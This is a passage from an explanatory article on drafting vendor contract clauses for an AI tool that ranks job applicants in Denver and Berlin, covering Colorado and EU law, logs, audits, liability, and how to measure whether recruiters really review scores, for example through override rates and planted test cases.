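In Colorado, a vendor owes documentation only for uses it marketed, contracted for or otherwise supported, and the clause's first sentence makes clear that ranking is one of them. It also prevents the vendor from arguing, after a discrimination claim, that it never intended the tool for hiring. The clause does not describe the tool as an aid for recruiters who read every CV, because the recruiters in Denver do not.

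> *Documents and training.* Before the tool goes live, the Vendor shall supply instructions for use and a list of known limitations. It shall also train each reviewer for four hours, using at least ten applications that the tool scored wrongly. No training material shall include an instruction to treat a score as correct.

Colorado requires a trained reviewer, and the AI Act will require competent overseers once its high-risk rules apply. If the clause didn't set a number of hours, the vendor could send a link to its help pages and call that training. The clause's last sentence responds to Colorado's October draft. According to Mondaq, internal materials that directed staff to treat an output as authoritative were a factor in deciding whether the output had influenced a decision. A vendor's slide reading "trust the score" could therefore become evidence against the employer.

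Four hours of training may still teach reviewers little, because in the experiments practice and explanations did not help people disregard bad advice. The company should therefore test afterwards whether its reviewers catch the tool's mistakes.

> *Evidence and main factors.* The tool shall show each application as the applicant submitted it and hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a provisional view. It shall then show the five factors that most affected the score, in words the reviewer can check against the application.

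A reviewer in Colorado must have access to the principal factors behind an output, and the recruiter in Berlin needs them to decide whether to give a score any weight. The clause requires that the score be hidden at first because of the experimental results. It also requires the original application, because an AI-written summary might break Colorado's rule against AI assistance in a review.

The parties are most likely to dispute how much detail the vendor must provide. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, an employer violated the duty to notify applicants if it could not explain how the tool had influenced the decision. Lawyers disagree about what the October version requires. National Law Review lists the principal reasons for the outcome among the things a notice must contain, while Mondaq reports that the draft removed the separate requirement to give those reasons. An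 employer that obtains the main factors by contract can comply on either reading.

The words "that the reviewer can check" rule out a display such as "factor C17: –12". Seyfarth notes that Colorado's proposed rules would not let employers answer applicants' data requests with unexplained internal codes, so the employer needs plain descriptions anyway. The vendor can still keep its formula and source code confidential.

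> *Override.* A reviewer may restore, reject or re-rank any applicant. The change takes effect at once, without the Vendor's consent or any charge, and the tool shall not reverse it.

Every legal test of human involvement includes authority to change the result. The clause prevents a vendor from treating an override as misuse or charging for a support ticket each time. It cannot remove restrictions that the employer imposes, so the employer also has to give reviewers this authority in their job descriptions.

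### Clauses on records, deadlines and changes

> *Logs.* For each application, the tool shall record the score, the model version, the factors it displayed, which documents the reviewer opened and for how long, and the reviewer's decision and reasons. The Vendor shall export these records within five working days of a request. The Vendor shall keep records for jobs in Colorado for three years, and records for jobs in Germany for six months or until any dispute ends, whichever is later.

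These logs would give the company the kind of evidence that Uber lacked in Amsterdam, and they nearly match the records that Contestability asked Colorado to require. The export deadline replaces the default in the Commission's model clauses, which give the buyer the logs only when the contract ends.

The two retention periods differ because Colorado requires three years of records, while the GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. German employers commonly delete rejected applicants' files after about six months. A single three-year period would be simpler to run but probably unlawful for most of the Berlin files.

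The logs can also be used to monitor the recruiters. If the Berlin office has a works council, German law gives it a say over software that can track employees' performance, so the company should reach an agreement with the council before signing the contract.

> *Questions and requests.* The Vendor shall answer a reviewer's question about a score within five working days and forward any applicant's request to the Employer within two working days. The tool shall keep the applicant eligible for the job during a review.

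If an applicant in Denver asks for a review on 1 March, the company has to confirm the request by 11 March and finish the review by 15 April. If the vendor took six weeks to explain the score, the reviewer would have three days left. According to Ogletree Deakins, the attorney general's office asked in its consultation whether vendors should have to help employers answer such requests. The October draft merely permitted employers to contract for that help, so an employer that wants a deadline for the vendor should put one in the contract.

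The last sentence anticipates another feature of that draft, which National Law Review describes as a duty to pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while the employer corrects data. The software can keep the applicant on the list but cannot stop the company from filling the vacancy.

> *Model changes.* The parties shall keep a set of 200 invented applications. The Vendor shall give 30 days' notice of any change that moves the scores of more than four of them by five points or more. The Employer may test the new version first, and may keep the old one for 90 days.

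The clause gives the employer notice before a change, which Colorado's statute does not guarantee. A fixed test set also lets the parties rely on a count instead of arguing over whether a change is "material" or "substantial." The test set uses invented applications so that the company does not have to keep real applicants' data for testing.

A vendor that runs one version for all its customers will probably refuse to maintain the old one. The company could then ask for the right to stop using the scores until it finishes testing. The vendor will also want an exception for urgent security fixes, which is reasonable if it runs the test set immediately afterwards.

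> *Audit.* Once a year, and after any change that requires notice, the Employer or an independent auditor may test the tool and inspect its records, including for differences in scores between groups of applicants. The Employer shall pay for each audit unless the audit finds a breach.

The GDPR already requires a processor to allow audits of how it handles personal data, but a vendor could argue that these audits do not cover whether the scores are accurate or fair. The clause rules out that argument. The frequency and the division of costs follow the Commission's model. Comparing groups can reveal patterns that individual reviews miss.

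> *Suspension.* The Employer may stop using the tool at once if it reasonably suspects that scores are wrong or discriminatory. The Vendor shall keep applications and records available and shall not charge for the period of suspension unless tests show that the scores were sound.

Under the AI Act, deployers will have to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. Many software contracts set a minimum fee or volume, so without this clause the vendor could claim payment for the months when the company had suspended the system to comply. SCL's alternative clauses also provide for suspension.

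> *Liability.* Each party shall bear the damages that result from its own breach of anti-discrimination law. If the parties settle a claim before a court has divided the fault, an independent arbitrator shall divide it.

> *Late information.* If the Vendor misses a deadline for answering a reviewer, it shall pay the Employer's reasonable extra costs.

Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately because of Colorado's limits on indemnities. The contract puts the two promises in separate clauses in case a court strikes one out. The arbitrator sets the parties' shares after a settlement.

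Colorado's ban does not apply to claims under German law, so the parties could agree on a broader indemnity for Berlin. They may need one, because the GDPR lets a person claim full compensation from either company if both are responsible for the damage, and leaves the companies to divide the cost between themselves.

### Measures of real involvement

The clauses give reviewers information and authority, but a recruiter could have both and still approve every score without thinking. Vendors' contracts often address this by requiring "meaningful human oversight", a phrase both sides can accept because they don't have to define it.

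In September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* similarly asked Colorado's regulator for objective indicators of real human involvement. It suggested authority to review relevant information, to consider additional factors, and to approve, modify or reject a recommendation. These are easy to verify, but they all describe what a reviewer is allowed to do, so a recruiter who never opened a CV could satisfy them all.

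The time reviewers spend is the most obvious measure of what they actually do, but practitioners disagree about using it. The Chamber's suggestions did not include time, but the Department of Law made it relevant whether the decision-maker had "the time reasonably necessary", without setting a number of minutes. Staney, who has worked in recruiting for twenty years, thinks the rule lets speed be used as evidence against employers, who bought these tools to get through applicants faster.

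A contractual minimum review time of five minutes per application, for example, would expose a recruiter who rejects fifty people in one click. But it would waste time on an applicant who lacks a licence that the job legally requires, and a recruiter could meet it by leaving a file open without reading it. It is more useful to report how many files reviewers closed in under a minute and then read a sample of those files.

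### What an override rate can prove

Override rates look more promising because they concern results. Suppose the tool is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer handles 300 cases. If she catches every error, she should make about 15 overrides. If the errors also occur independently, the chance that she makes none is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 million. Zero overrides in 300 cases is a strong warning that she is not catching the errors.

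The strength of the warning depends on the tool's error rate, which the company may not know. If the tool is wrong in only 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer has about a 5% chance of finding nothing to override in 300 cases. An override rate above zero is also weak evidence that the review works. With a 5% error rate, a reviewer who catches only one error in five still has about a 95% chance of making at least one override in 300 cases.

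Requiring a minimum override rate would be a mistake. A recruiter who had to override 5% of scores and had reached only 3% by December could most easily make up the difference by changing borderline scores at random. Some applicants would lose an interview just so the recruiter could meet the quota. A quota would also penalize reviewers if the tool improved and fewer scores needed correcting.

The company uses planted test cases to measure directly how often recruiters catch errors. It adds invented applications with deliberately wrong scores to their normal work and counts how many of those scores they correct. One application might describe four years as a "remuneration officer" and carry a score of 58. The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist includes a similar suggestion, and airports similarly test X-ray screeners by adding images of weapons to scans of bags that don't contain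 them.

The set also needs some invented applications with sound scores, because a reviewer who overturned every score would catch every planted error. The vendor has to let the company set a score by hand, and it has to remove the invented applicants before they take anyone's place on a shortlist.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Written authority to override | A reviewer without the power to disagree | Says nothing about whether anyone uses it |
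| Files closed in under a minute | Decisions that nobody considered | Some cases are easy, and an open file may be unread |
| A reason drawn from the application | A reviewer who never looked at it | The reviewer can write the reason to fit the score |
| Overrides | A reviewer who accepts everything | Depends on how often the tool is wrong |
| Planted cases | How many known errors reviewers catch | The errors may be unlike real ones, and reviewers may recognise them |

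Planted cases also require someone to decide the right answer. That is easy when the tool has missed four years of experience, but harder when two sensible recruiters would disagree about a candidate. The tests therefore work best for measuring whether reviewers catch clear mistakes, and reviewers who score well on them could still miss that a tool slightly favours one group.

### A weak clause and its repair

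Vendors' standard terms might contain a sentence such as this:

> The Customer shall ensure meaningful human oversight of all decisions made using the Service.

The clause does not require the vendor to do anything, not even provide a screen that shows the reviewer why a score is low. If an applicant wins a claim, the vendor can cite the bad decision as proof that the oversight was not meaningful. The employer can reply that its recruiters had the final say, and neither can show that the other is wrong. The clause also sets the same rule for Denver and Berlin, although the law requires a person to look at every application only in Berlin.

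A repaired version for Berlin might be:

> Before the Employer rejects an applicant, a trained reviewer shall open the application, record a provisional view before seeing the score, and write at least one reason drawn from the application. Each quarter, the Employer shall add 25 invented applications with wrong scores and 10 with correct scores to the reviewers' work, and the Vendor shall provide the functions needed to do so. If the reviewers miss nine or more of the wrong scores, or make no overrides in 300 consecutive genuine applications, the parties shall together examine 50 recent decisions within 15 working days and correct the cause. Neither result is in itself a breach.

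The threshold of nine missed errors out of 25 balances false alarms against missed problems. A team that catches 80% of errors would reach it in about 5% of quarters, so it would face an unnecessary examination roughly once in five years. A team that catches only half would reach it in about 95% of quarters. The invented applications add about 23 hours a year to Berlin's 333.

The last sentence of the clause matters to the employer because, if a poor result were a breach, the employer would have a reason to plant easy cases and the vendor could use the test to escape its share of the blame. A joint examination also allows for the possibility that the tool was at fault rather than the reviewers. If the reviewers overturned 60 of 300 genuine scores, the parties should examine the software first.

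Denver needs a different test because it carries out only about 21 reviews a quarter, and 35 invented ones would outnumber them. The company could ask a second trained person to repeat five reviews each quarter without seeing the first results. At 40 minutes each, this would take a little over three hours. Five reviews are too few to estimate an error rate, but if the second person disagrees with three of the first results, the company has a reason to look at the rest.
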